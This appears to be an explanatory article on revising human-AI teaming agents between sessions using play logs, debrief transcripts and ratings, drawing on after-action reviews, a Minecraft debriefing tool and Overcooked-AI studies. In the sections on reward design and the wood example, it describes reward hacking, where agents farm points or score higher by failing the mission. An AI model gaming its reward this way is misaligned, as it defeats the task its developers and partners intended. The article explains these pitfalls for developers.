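# Revising an agent after a session from records of its play with people

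## After-action reviews, records of play and two ways to change an agent

When a person and an AI agent finish a task together, such as a round of a cooperative video game, software has usually logged what each of them did. The person may also have talked the session over afterwards or marked up a recording of it. Between-session revision means using such records to change the agent before it plays again. If the agent follows rules that people can read, a language model can rewrite them. If the agent is a neural network, developers can turn the records into a reward, a numerical score for behaviour, and retrain the network to score higher. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, suggested both methods as future work for a debriefing tool they had built around the game Minecraft. They took the idea of a debriefing,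 and much of its vocabulary, from the training of soldiers, pilots and doctors.

### The after-action review

In an after-action review, the people who carried out a task discuss what was meant to happen, what happened and what to change. The U.S. Army developed the practice in the 1970s. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in interventional radiology, the Army drew on interviews its historians had held with soldiers straight after battles in the Second World War. It also drew on its experience with critiques, which senior leaders had for years delivered as lectures. These were typically negative in tone and seemed to do units more harm than good. In the new format, the leader asked open questions and the participants criticised their own performance.

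*The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) divides a review into four parts. Participants go over what was supposed to occur, establish what did occur, determine what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task differently next time. The first part sets the standard (the commander's intent and the performance measures for each task), and without a standard nobody can call an action a fault. Observers note the time of everything they see so that they can merge their notes into one account. At the end, the unit names who is responsible for each change.

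Leaders then have to follow up. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) lists immediate retraining and revising standard operating procedures among the possible actions. A unit can therefore practise until its behaviour changes or rewrite the procedure it works from, and developers of an AI agent have roughly the same choice.

Medical schools and hospitals use a similar discussion after simulated cases. Abulebda, Auerbach and Limaiem, in the online medical reference StatPearls (2024), describe many competing formats with no agreed best one, though most move from the participants' reactions to an analysis of events and then to lessons for the next case. One format is a seven-step adaptation of the Army's review. In the analysis, the debriefer "works backward from an observed performance gap" to the assumptions, goals and knowledge behind it, according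 to Rudolph and colleagues, quoted in *Rethinking real-time learning in debriefing*. A debriefer can ask a trainee nurse about these, but with a software agent, someone has to recover the equivalent from the log or from the agent's own rules. Gu and colleagues do this by using a language model to answer a person's questions about what the agent did and why, and they call the result an after-action explanation.

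Dodge, Khanna and colleagues had already adapted the after-action review for AI in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, which gives people who have to assess an agent a set procedure to follow. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended the procedure to more complex environments in *Why did my AI agent lose?*. In *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues argue that an overall pass or fail is not enough, because users need to locate an agent's faults before they can decide when to rely on it. Revising an agent between sessions also requires locating its faults, and then repairing them.

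### Errors of perception, decision and execution

Military debriefers commonly sort an error by the stage at which it arose. The stages are usually called perception, decision and execution, though Roth and Gogalniceanu (2026), in *The Fighter Pilot Debrief*, call them input, decision and output. The stages come in order, so a pilot has made a decision error only if the pilot understood the situation correctly, and an execution error only if both the understanding and the decision were right.

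An agent's errors in the game Overcooked-AI can be sorted into errors of perception, decision and execution. Researchers often use the game to study cooperation between people and AI agents. Two cooks collect ingredients, put them in pots, fetch dishes and deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. Suppose a finished soup sits in a pot and the agent never collects it. If the agent's input still listed the soup as cooking, the error was in perception. If the input listed the soup as ready but the agent went for another onion, the error was in its decision. If the agent chose to collect the soup but its route-finding kept steering it into the other cook, the error was in execution.

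The label matters because it indicates what to repair. A better rule about finished soups won't help an agent whose input is wrong or one that cannot get round its partner. Labelling is less clear-cut for a neural network that maps the screen directly to button presses, because it has no separate stages to inspect and the label has to be guessed from its behaviour.

Roth and Gogalniceanu report that fighter pilots looking for the right moment may spend half an hour on one minute of combat, going through it four to six seconds at a time. Brandon Williams, a former fighter pilot, advises flight instructors in AOPA's *How debriefs build better pilots* to keep asking "why" until they reach the earliest factor that contributed to the problem, which he calls the root cause. The 131st Bomb Wing's *The Art of the Debrief, Part 2* defines the term in much the same way.

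### Three kinds of record

A **play log** is the machine record of a session. It contains the states of the game, the actions, and the events, with their times. Some logs include every time step, and others include only the moments when something changed. A log is good evidence of what happened, but it does not record what the person hoped would happen. For example, if two cooks both fetch a dish, the log is the same whether the person found this infuriating or did not notice.

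A **debrief transcript** is the record of what the person said and heard in the review after the session. It can supply the missing intention ("I was getting the dish, you should have stayed with the onions"). It can also contain mistakes, because people misremember and language models sometimes give confident wrong answers about a log. A developer who revises an agent from the transcript alone may build such a mistake into the agent, so it is worth keeping the log with the transcript.

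People can also add **ratings or marks** to a recording afterwards: a score for the whole game, a thumbs-down at one moment, or a preference for one clip over another. Decker, Sapp and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice®*, distinguish feedback, which goes one way, from debriefing, which is an exchange. A rating is feedback in this sense. It takes a second to give, so developers can collect many, but they can't ask the rater what was wrong.

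### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

An agent's policy is the rule or network that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Overcooked-AI in which the agent observes what each cook is holding, the status of the pots and the objects on the counters. The agent chooses among whole errands such as "get an onion", and a route planner works out the individual steps.

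A reward function gives a number for what happens at each moment. The simplest one for the kitchen pays, say, 20 points when a soup is delivered and nothing otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many games and a training algorithm adjusts its policy so that the total reward tends to rise. Paleja and colleagues write the total for agent *i* as

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

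where $r_i^t$ is the reward at time step *t* and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-point soup counts for about 14.8 points if the cooks deliver it at step 30 and about 10.9 at step 60, so the agent has a reason to hurry.

### White-box and black-box agents

People can read and edit the policy of a white-box agent directly. It may be a short program or a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A small one for the kitchen could look like this:

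- If a soup is ready and the agent holds a dish, collect the soup.
- If a soup is ready and the agent's hands are empty, fetch a dish.
- Otherwise, work on the next soup.

If the person complains that both cooks keep fetching dishes, an editor, human or machine, can add "and the partner is not holding a dish" to the second line, and anyone can check what changed. Larger trees are harder to read, and one with hundreds of branches is too long to read in practice. Paleja and colleagues therefore prune redundant branches and let their trees choose among errands instead of single steps. Each branch ends in a set of probabilities over actions, so even a reader who follows the right branch may learn only what the agent will probably do.

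A black-box agent's policy is a neural network, a large set of numbers learned in training. No single number represents "fetch a dish", and changing one can alter behaviour in situations unrelated to dishes. Developers therefore can't usefully edit the policy by hand. They change it through training, which they can steer, for example, by changing the reward.

They can get a new reward in two ways. One is reward code, a reward function written as a program, which a language model can write from a person's comments. For the complaint about dishes, the program might keep the 20 points for a soup and subtract 5 whenever the agent picks up a dish while its partner is already holding one. People can read this rule and object to it. But the program can only use quantities that the game makes available, so "stop getting in my way" has to become a distance or a count of collisions.

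A reward model, by contrast, is a reward function learned from human judgements, usually by a neural network. In one common method people compare two clips, A and B, and training fits a score *R* so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The model can capture qualities that nobody knows how to program. But it is a second black box, and it may have learned to favor something incidental, such as longer clips, instead of the quality people had in mind.

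### Two meanings of "offline"

Gu and colleagues distinguish "online" refinement of a policy, during a session with a person, from "offline" refinement, for which they would use the transcript of the debriefing. Their "offline" therefore means between sessions and does not specify how the agent changes.

Offline reinforcement learning is a narrower term for training on a fixed set of recorded experience, with no further interaction. An agent that plays ten thousand simulated kitchen games overnight has changed between sessions, but it has not done offline reinforcement learning because it produced new experience as it went. An agent whose decision tree was edited by a language model has not done it either, because nothing was trained.

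An algorithm trained only on a fixed record can misjudge actions that the record doesn't include. If nobody in the recorded games ever passed an onion across the counter, the data contain no evidence of what happens when someone does, but the algorithm may still assign that action a high value by extrapolating from other actions. A record of a few sessions with one person will leave out many such actions.

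### From one session to the next

Between-session revision runs in a loop: record the session, find the fault, change the policy or the reward, test the result, play again.

Finding the fault involves credit assignment, which means working out which decision caused a good or bad result. Both cooks in Overcooked-AI receive the same points for a soup, so the score alone does not even show which cook was responsible. Reinforcement learning assigns credit statistically, over many games. A person can do it in one sentence, by complaining that the agent should have fetched a dish when the last onion went in, though the person may have picked the wrong moment.

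Changing the reward risks reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward as written but fails at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if a developer wants more teamwork and gives the agent 3 points each time it puts an onion on the shared counter, the agent can pick up and put down the same onion until time runs out, earning points without making any soup. Edits to a white-box policy can go wrong too, but they give the agent no score to exploit, and the developer can see the faulty line.

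An acceptance test determines whether the revised policy replaces the old one. A developer might put the new policy into situations from the play log and check whether it now makes the choice the person asked for. This works for a single decision but badly for a whole game, because the person would have responded differently to the new agent's actions, and the log contains only their responses to the old agent.

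Developers therefore need a partner model for whole games, a simulated substitute for the human teammate, which they can also use for training. Paleja and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. One fits simulated partners to recordings of human play, which can be expensive, and the other trains the agent with a varied population of artificial partners. With either approach, the agent may learn to cook well with simulated partners but remain a poor partner for the person who complained.

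Only the next session with that person can settle this, and even then a better score could have another cause, because people also learn between sessions. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes asking why the agent kept fetching dishes may leave the dishes to the agent next time, and the team would improve even if nobody had changed the policy. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a comparison group that goes through the same review and then plays with the unrevised agent.

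## The Minecraft debriefing tool and its proposal for revising agents

Gu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a version of Minecraft in which a person and an AI agent work on a task together. They also built a web page where the person can replay the session afterwards and ask a language model about it. The U.S. Department of Defense funded the work. They wanted a richer setting than Overcooked-AI. Minecraft players see the world only from where they stand, as people and mobile robots do, so each can easily lose track of what the other is doing. Many people also already know the game, so fewer participants in an experiment will improve simply because they are learning to play.

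### The house-building task

The person and the agent have 15 minutes to build a house. They start in a flat, empty world with a floor plan on the ground, towers of building material, a crafting table for making tools and a chest for passing materials to each other. The mission succeeds only if they complete the house to its specification before time runs out.

The main agent follows a decision tree, which Gu and colleagues adapted from an earlier Minecraft study. The tree has five phases, and the agent moves to later phases as the house reaches set percentages of completion. Its behaviour also depends on the person's current activity, which the software estimates from their location. The agent can gather materials, craft tools and put things in the chest. Only the person can place blocks, so the agent helps only if it supplies what the person needs.

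The testbed includes a second agent, which uses ChatGPT to turn typed instructions into commands and can place blocks itself. When it has no command for an instruction, it writes new code during the game.

The server logs the session as a list of timed events. It adds an entry when something changes, such as a player's position, inventory or current action, which makes the file easier to analyse than one with an entry for every time step. For the decision-tree agent, each entry also includes the current phase, the active branches of the tree and the agent's decision. Because a decision tree, unlike a neural network, has rules to log, a developer can see both that the agent went to chop wood and which rule sent it there.

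### The replay and the chat

The review page plays two videos side by side, one from the person's viewpoint and one from the agent's. The videos are synchronised on a single timeline that marks the moments when the agent made a decision, so the person can find where its behaviour changed without searching through 15 minutes of footage. A chat window next to the videos is connected to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

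With each question, the tool sends GPT-4 the conversation so far, the event log and the time showing in the video. It also sends a document, written by the developers before the mission, that describes the task and its phases, what each agent can do and how it makes decisions. If the person asks "why is it going over there?", GPT-4 can use the time to find the relevant log entries.

GPT-4 does not receive the video. If the person jumped up and down to get the agent's attention, anyone watching the replay would understand, but the log might contain only small changes in position.

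The developers' document is the standard for the review, as the commander's intent is in the Army's version. Gu and colleagues expect people to use the tool to look for differences between what the agent is supposed to do and what it does. The document therefore has to be accurate. If a developer describes a rule as they meant to write it but the code differs, GPT-4 may explain the agent's behaviour by a rule the agent does not have.

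Gu and colleagues outline an experiment to test the tool but report no results. Participants would build a house with the agent three times. After each attempt, some would use the tool and others would not. The experimenters could also add random errors to the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether participants worked out why it was behaving oddly. They would measure the team's performance and how smoothly each participant and the agent worked together.

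The agent's policy would stay the same throughout, so the participants who used the tool could also serve as the comparison group in a study of revised agents.

### The proposal

Gu and colleagues discuss revising the agent in one paragraph of the paper, under future work. They write that the transcript of the person's conversation with the tool "can be used to update the agent's policy". With a white-box agent, the language model "may be able to directly modify policies". With a black-box agent, it may be able to "design a reward function that can be used alongside reinforcement learning". They add that people could also type comments during a session, which developers could use in a similar way.

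In their proposal, Gu and colleagues would update the agent from the transcript. They do not mention the log, although GPT-4 needs it to answer questions. They also do not describe how to test the new policy before the next session. Their testbed has no agent on which to try the reward function, because neither of its two agents, a decision tree and a language model with a library of commands, learns by reinforcement.

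Elsewhere in the paper, they warn about code that language models write, in reference to their second agent. They report that such agents cannot handle a broad instruction like building a house from given resources, or write policy code that infers what a person is doing or wants. When the agent does write code, the user will probably have to "painstakingly find out where the errors" are and correct them by hand.

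A good revision of the decision tree would often also require inferring what the person wants, so the warning is relevant to the proposal. It is less serious there because a developer who revises an agent between sessions has time to test the edit first, whereas the second agent writes code in the middle of a game. The edit can also be much smaller than a whole policy. The warning describes the models of 2024, so it is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

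### A worked example: too much wood

Gu and colleagues give an example of how someone might use the tool. While watching the replay, a person notices that the agent kept chopping wood after the person had enough for the whole house. The person asks GPT-4 which phase of the decision tree the agent was in at the time. The answer helps the person understand why the agent carried on and work with it better in the next game, but the agent itself stays the same.

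The same complaint could be used to change the agent. The rules and numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the house needs 40 logs. The person has collected all 40 but has not placed any yet, and the agent chops another 20. The log shows that it was following these rules:

- If the house is less than half built, chop a log.
- Otherwise, mine stone.

The rules depend on how much of the house is standing, and only the person can place blocks. The agent will therefore go on chopping until the person starts to build, however much wood the team has. A language model could edit the first rule:

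- If the house is less than half built **and the team has fewer logs than the house still needs**, chop a log.
- Otherwise, mine stone.

The word "still" matters because the team needs fewer logs as the person builds. If an editor had the agent compare the team's logs with the 40 in the plan, the agent would stop at the moment the person complained about. But once the person put ten logs into the walls, the team would have 30 left, and the agent would go back to the trees for ten that nobody needed.

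A developer can test the edit on situations from the session record. When the person has 40 logs and has placed none, the new rule should send the agent to mine stone. At the start of the game, when nobody has any wood, it should still send the agent to chop. Both versions of the edit pass these two tests. To catch the hasty version, the developer also has to test a moment after the person has begun to build.

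The edit will work only if the agent made a wrong decision, not if it misperceived something, such as how many wood logs the person had. The developer can check this in the session record, which contains both the inventory and the branch the agent followed.

If the agent were a neural network, the language model would write reward code instead. It might give the agent 1 point for each percent of the house that the team builds and subtract 0.1 for each surplus log, meaning a log that the agent chops when the team already has enough:

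$$\text{score} = \text{percent built} - 0.1 \times \text{surplus logs}$$

For the session in the complaint, the 20 surplus logs lower the agent's score by 2 points. If the team finished the house, the agent scores 98 instead of the 100 it would have scored if it had stopped chopping in time.

Suppose the language model makes a small mistake and subtracts 0.1 for every log the agent chops, whether or not the log is surplus. In every case scored below, the team finishes the house.

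| What the agent does | Penalty on surplus logs | Penalty on every log |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chops 20 logs after the person has gathered 40 | 98 | 98 |
| Gathers the 40 logs that the house needs | 100 | 96 |
| Leaves all the wood to the person | 100 | 100 |

With the mistake in the code, the agent scores highest by never touching a tree. It scores lower for gathering exactly the right amount of wood than for the behaviour the person complained about. Scoring the original session would not reveal the mistake, because both versions of the code give that session 98.

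The agent could even score higher by failing the mission, a small case of reward hacking. If the person has to gather all the wood and runs out of time with the house 97% built, the agent scores 97, one point more than if it had fetched the 40 logs and the team had finished.

The person's complaint does not determine how large the penalty should be either. At 0.1 per log, the penalty for ten unwanted logs equals the reward for 1% of the house. The person said only that there was too much wood, so the language model would have to guess how to weigh extra logs against the house, or ask.

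Retraining would also take far more play than the person could supply. Ten thousand 15-minute games would take about 104 days on one server at normal speed. Developers could run many servers at once, but every game would need a partner model to place the blocks. If the partner model always gathered its own wood, the agent might learn to leave the wood alone even under the correct reward.

### How well people find an agent's faults

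In the wood example, the person notices the problem and asks the right question. The AAR/AI studies, which adapted the after-action review for people assessing an AI agent, give some idea of how often this happens. Khanna and colleagues distinguish a failure, a bad decision the user can see, from a fault, the mistaken reasoning that caused it. People can complain about a failure as soon as they see it, but an editor has to find the fault. In the wood example, the failure is the 20 extra logs and the fault is the missing condition in the rule.

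All the studies used Tug of War, a game the researchers built in the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players take up to 40 turns. On each turn they choose which buildings to buy, which then produce troops that march down one of two lanes towards the enemy's base. The agent under review chose its moves with a search tree. It listed promising moves, predicted how the opponent would reply and what the board would look like, repeated this one step further and picked the move that seemed most likely to win. Participants could look at part of this tree.

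In the review, a facilitator first explained the game and the agent's objectives. Participants then went through a series of the agent's decisions and answered questions about each one. The questions were modelled on those in the Army's review.

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, tried the procedure with 11 students, one at a time. Dodge and colleagues reported on the same 11 students and added a second study with 22 more. Only one of the original 11 said the procedure had not helped. Several others said it kept their thinking organised or showed them what to look at. These responses are encouraging, but neither study had a group that assessed the agent without the procedure, so neither can show that it improved anyone's assessment.

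The second study compared two kinds of explanation. Some participants saw only the value the agent gave each possible move, while others could also see the future positions it predicted. Those who saw only values made four reports of faults in the agent's reasoning, all of them disagreements with its strategy, such as asking why it had not spent all its money. Those who could also see the predictions made nine. Some of these also questioned the strategy, but others identified a particular prediction as wrong, which gives a developer something specific to investigate.

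Dodge and colleagues also found that people read too much into what they saw. Several of the first 11 participants seemed certain about the agent's long-term plan, and one felt sure it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. But the agent looked only two steps ahead, and nothing in the explanation showed a longer plan. If a debrief transcript included a comment like this, a language model might try to change a plan that the agent never had.

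Khanna and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken an AI class. They assigned 33 to the review and 32 to a comparison group. Everyone watched the agent lose a game, saw the same explanations and looked for problems in its reasoning at two decision points, which contained ten known faults. For example, the agent expected two troops of a certain type to appear when it had only one building to produce them. The faults had arisen naturally in the agent's training, although the researchers exaggerated some that people in earlier trials had rarely noticed.

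The review group had to answer extra questions about why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. They also had to finish examining one row of the search tree before moving to the next, and they could label the problems they found. The comparison group only described what the agent had done and could search the tree in any order.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
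|---|---:|---:|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that counted as correct (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Khanna and colleagues summarise this by saying that the review group were almost six times as likely to find any given fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two groups' recall, the share of faults they found. The review group's recall was a little under three times the other group's.

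The reports that lowered precision were not necessarily wrong. The researchers gave credit for each fault only once, so repeated reports of the same fault lowered a participant's score. They also told participants to report whatever they considered a problem, and a reasonable objection to the agent's strategy would not match any of the ten faults.

The experiment is good evidence that the whole procedure helps, but it can't show which part helps. The review group also spent longer on the task, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time. Within that group, people who gave the problems descriptive labels such as "health prediction" tended to find more faults. Labelling may have helped them see patterns, or people who already understood the agent may have written better labels.

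Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults. This probably understates how well a Minecraft player would do with a problem like the extra wood. Khanna's participants watched two AI players and had to find errors inside a search tree, in sessions of about two hours. Someone building a house is directly affected when a partner brings the wrong material, and doesn't need a diagram to notice. But mistakes that don't inconvenience the person may never come up in the conversation, so a developer who relies on complaints will mostly fix the faults that annoy people.

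Better ways of searching recordings might help. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that finds clips of an agent's play to match a user's description. For example, in a game where a frog must cross a busy road, the agent sometimes moved backwards for no obvious reason. A user could ask for every clip in which it did this while the road immediately ahead was clear. People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with a fixed selection of clips.

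The Minecraft tool replays one session at a time. With a search like this over many sessions, the person who complained about the wood could check whether the agent always over-collects or did so only once. A developer could also use the clips to test the new rule in more situations.

### How accurately language models explain an agent's behaviour

The person in the wood example relies on GPT-4 to identify which phase the agent was in, and a wrong answer would end up in the transcript.

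Early attempts to explain robots' behaviour from their logs struggled with accuracy. According to Gu and colleagues, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2023) gave a language model various logs from an autonomous robot and found serious problems with the accuracy of its explanations. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues (2024) had the system retrieve relevant parts of the log before answering. People in their user study found the explanations clear, but they were still not consistently accurate.

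In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined how a language model's explanation of an agent's behavior depends on the information the model receives. Their main test was a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a building, where an engineer agent cleared rubble and a medic agent treated the victims underneath. The researchers programmed the agents with different strategies. Under "Rescue", the agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, while under "Search" they explored the whole building first. Because the researchers knew which strategy each agent was following, they could check whether GPT-4's explanations were correct.

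The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. The first contained a record of the agent's states and actions, much like an ordinary play log. The second contained a decision path, the list of yes-or-no conditions that led to the action. The third contained only the action to be explained and a description of the task.

To get the decision paths, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and followed it from the top to the action in question. This can also work for a neural network, because the tree is fitted to the agent's behaviour and doesn't have to be part of the agent. But the training method collects new examples as it goes, so developers need to be able to run the agent and can't work from the log of one session alone.

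The hardest cases were those in which both strategies would produce the same action. An engineer who walks east might be going to clear rubble or to explore another room, and only its next move would show which. The table gives the share of explanations in these cases that identified the strategy correctly. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

| What GPT-4 received | Agent following "Rescue" | Agent following "Search" |
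|---|---:|---:|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| States and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission would clear rubble and help victims as soon as it could. That was a good guess when the agent was following "Rescue" but always wrong otherwise. Adding the record of states and actions did not correct this assumption, but adding the decision path did, because under "Search" the path consisted largely of checks for unexplored rooms.

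Each group had only 20 explanations, so the percentages are rough. An explainer that was right 14% of the time would still get none of 20 right about 5% of the time. But the gap between 0% and 90% is far too large to be explained by the small samples.

The decision path was less good at showing the agent's specific goal. In the ambiguous "Search" cases, only 35% of the explanations that used the path identified that goal. When the agent was one step from its goal, 70% of the explanations that used the path identified it, compared with 95% of those that used the states and actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the language model the agent's current observation as well as the path.

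The Minecraft tool already does something close to this for its decision-tree agent, since the log contains both the state of the game and the active branches. The agent actually followed these branches, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to use an imitation. GPT-4 should therefore have a better chance of explaining the extra wood than the 0% might suggest, although nobody has measured its accuracy in the Minecraft tool. For a neural network with an ordinary log, GPT-4 may describe what a sensible builder would have been doing. For example, it might tell the person that the agent was stocking up for the roof when the network had not learned to do that.

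People may not notice errors in an agent's explanations. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to predict the agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. With explanations from decision paths, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation, and not significantly different from the odds with explanations by a human expert. But when participants marked statements they thought were false or illogical, their marks were not significantly related to the real errors.

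Participants also showed no clear preference for the explanations from decision paths over those from states and actions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but said they liked it anyway because it could have been true of another agent. The study was small and its participants were university students, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't treat an explanation as correct just because the person in the transcript accepted it.

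GPT-4 is now an old model, and Zhang and colleagues expect explanations to improve as language models do. A better model could still pick the wrong strategy when the record fits two equally well, unless it requested more evidence or reported the uncertainty.

Developers can check some answers against the log. If GPT-4 tells the person that the agent was in its second phase six minutes into the game, a developer can look up that entry. A neural network's log records no phases, and even a decision tree that closely imitates the network may choose the same action for a different reason. The developer can instead test the explanation by running the agent again. If the agent was collecting wood for the roof, it should stop chopping when the roof is finished.

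## The Overcooked study: people edit the agent, or the agent retrains on their play

Gu and colleagues proposed two ways of revising an agent between sessions but did not test either. Paleja and colleagues, several of whom work at the same laboratory, ran an experiment with Overcooked-AI in which the agent could change between rounds. Some participants edited the agent's decision tree themselves. For others, software retrained the tree on records of their play. The experiment did not include a language model or a debriefing.

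### Agents that cook alone

Paleja and colleagues first tested how well existing agents work with people. They took a publicly available agent, trained with simulated partners that imitated human play, and put it in a ring-shaped kitchen with a counter in the middle. Two cooks can save a lot of walking by passing onions across the counter. When the person put an onion on the counter for the agent, the agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person instead copied the agent, and both cooks circled the kitchen to fetch their own ingredients, the team scored 40.

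They then designed a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, where a soup mixing onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. They tested it with two fixed scripts. When two cooks each worked alone on single-ingredient soups, they scored 306. When they shared ingredients across the counter to make mixed soups, they scored 408, a third more, even though passing things took time.

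They also trained a neural network for this kitchen by Fictitious Co-Play, in which the agent practises with many simulated partners of different skill levels. The network scored about as much as the script for working alone, and people who played with it did not do much better. About a third of its 96 practice partners acted at random. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the network learned to do everything itself because its partners' help was unreliable, but they did not test this by training one without the random partners.

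### Five groups and two kitchens

The experiment had 50 participants, ten in each of five groups.

| Group | Agent | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The participant edits the tree |
| Retraining | Decision tree | Software retrains the tree and the participant looks at the result |
| Visible tree | Decision tree | The participant looks at the tree, which never changes |
| Hidden tree | Decision tree | The participant takes a short break |
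| Network | Neural network | The participant takes a short break |

Participants played four rounds of 200 time steps in each of two kitchens, Optional Collaboration and Forced Coordination. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they can make soup only by passing things over it. The experimenters told participants to aim for their highest score in the fourth round, which gave the editing and retraining groups three chances to change the agent first. The person and the agent moved at the same pace, because otherwise the agent's speed could have mattered more than how well the two worked together.

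The visible-tree group is nearly the right comparison group for a study of revision. People in it saw the agent's rules after every round and then played with the same agent. If the editing group did better, the edits are the most likely reason, although editing also made people think longer about the rules.

### The tree and the editing screen

The tree agent observes 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether a cook is holding an onion. Reinforcement learning cannot easily train a tree of plain yes-or-no questions, because a small change to a question usually has no effect on the score and so gives the algorithm no direction to follow. Paleja and colleagues therefore started with a smooth version of each question:

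$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)}}$$

Here **x** is the list of features, **w** gives each feature a weight, *b* is a threshold and α sets how sharply the answer switches from 0 to 1. A question that mixes 13 features would be unreadable, so when the agent acts, each question uses one feature and gives a definite yes or no. The training algorithm still uses the smooth version to calculate its adjustments.

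The training penalises any leaf (the end of a branch) that spreads its probabilities over many errands, because this makes the agent hard to predict. Leaves that always gave the same errand would have been even easier to understand, but trees built that way did not learn to play as well.

Small trees also learned badly. When the researchers tried sizes from 8 to 256 leaves in Forced Coordination, larger trees scored higher, so they trained trees with 256 leaves and pruned them afterwards. The pruning algorithm works from the top down and tracks the values each feature can still have. For example, if the first question is whether a soup is ready, asking it again on the "yes" branch has only one possible answer, so the algorithm deletes the branch that the agent can never reach. The pruned tree behaves exactly like the original.

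After pruning, the tree for Optional Collaboration had three leaves and the tree for Forced Coordination had two. In Forced Coordination, the agent checked one yes-or-no condition, and the result determined which of two sets of probabilities it used to pick an errand. Such a tree is easy to read, but it leaves out almost everything that happens in the kitchen.

Participants in the editing group could add or remove questions in the agent's decision tree, choose which feature a question tested, and change the errands and their probabilities. For example, someone who wanted mixed soups could add a question about whether there was a tomato on the counter, and have the agent pick it up if there was. The screen allowed up to four questions in a row, which gives at most 16 leaves. Participants could take as long as they liked, but they could not try out an edit before the next round. Paleja and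 colleagues suggest adding a simulation or an automatic check for faulty logic.

### Retraining for five minutes

In the retraining group, the software went through the same steps after each round:

1. It used the participant's recent play to adjust a model of how people play. This is called behavioural cloning, and the model learns to choose the action that the person chose in each situation.
2. The clone then took the person's place. The agent played simulated games with it for five minutes while reinforcement learning adjusted the tree.
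3. The software tested the new tree in simulated games with the clone. If the new tree was worse than the old one, it kept the old one.
4. The participant looked at the tree and started the next round.

In symbols, behavioural cloning adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is what the person did at step *t*, $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to that action.

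The third step is an acceptance test, which the editing group did not have. But the software used the same clone for training and for the test. If the clone had a quirk that no human player shares, such as always stepping aside, the agent could learn to rely on it and still pass the test.

Five minutes is also very short compared with the original training, which took about 12 hours for each agent. Paleja and colleagues chose the limit to keep the experiment practical and warn that the tree might not improve in that time. They do not report how often the new tree failed the test, so some participants may have played all four rounds with the same agent.

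The retraining changed the agent's practice partner but kept the same reward. The agent could therefore learn how someone played, but not how they would have liked to play. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the person who gave up on passing onions was recorded fetching their own. An agent retrained with a clone of that person would have no reason to start using the counter.

### Editing helped in one kitchen

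Paleja and colleagues compared the groups on each participant's best score over the four rounds. The table gives p-values, which estimate how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear if the groups did not differ.

| Group | Forced Coordination: network better? | Optional Collaboration: network better? | Optional Collaboration: editing better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Yes (p < 0.001) | No significant difference | – |
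| Retraining | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Visible tree | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Hidden tree | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |

The network group did best overall. In Optional Collaboration, the editing group beat the other three groups that had a tree agent, and its scores did not differ significantly from the network group's. But each group had only ten people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. No group came close to the 408 points scored by the script that shared ingredients.

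A best score out of four tends to be higher when the scores vary more, so this measure may favour a group whose agent keeps changing. The fourth round is a better test because everyone was trying for their highest score. In that round of Optional Collaboration, the editing group did significantly better than the visible-tree group, but not significantly better than the hidden-tree or retraining groups. This is some evidence that editing helps, but it is fragile, because the visible-tree and hidden-tree groups played with the same agent and we would expect a large effect to show against both.

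The editing and retraining groups also improved significantly between the first round and the fourth in Optional Collaboration, while the groups whose agent stayed the same did not. This is limited evidence for retraining, because one group's improvement can be significant and another's not even when both improved by similar amounts. The retraining group's best scores were also not significantly higher than those of the people whose tree never changed.

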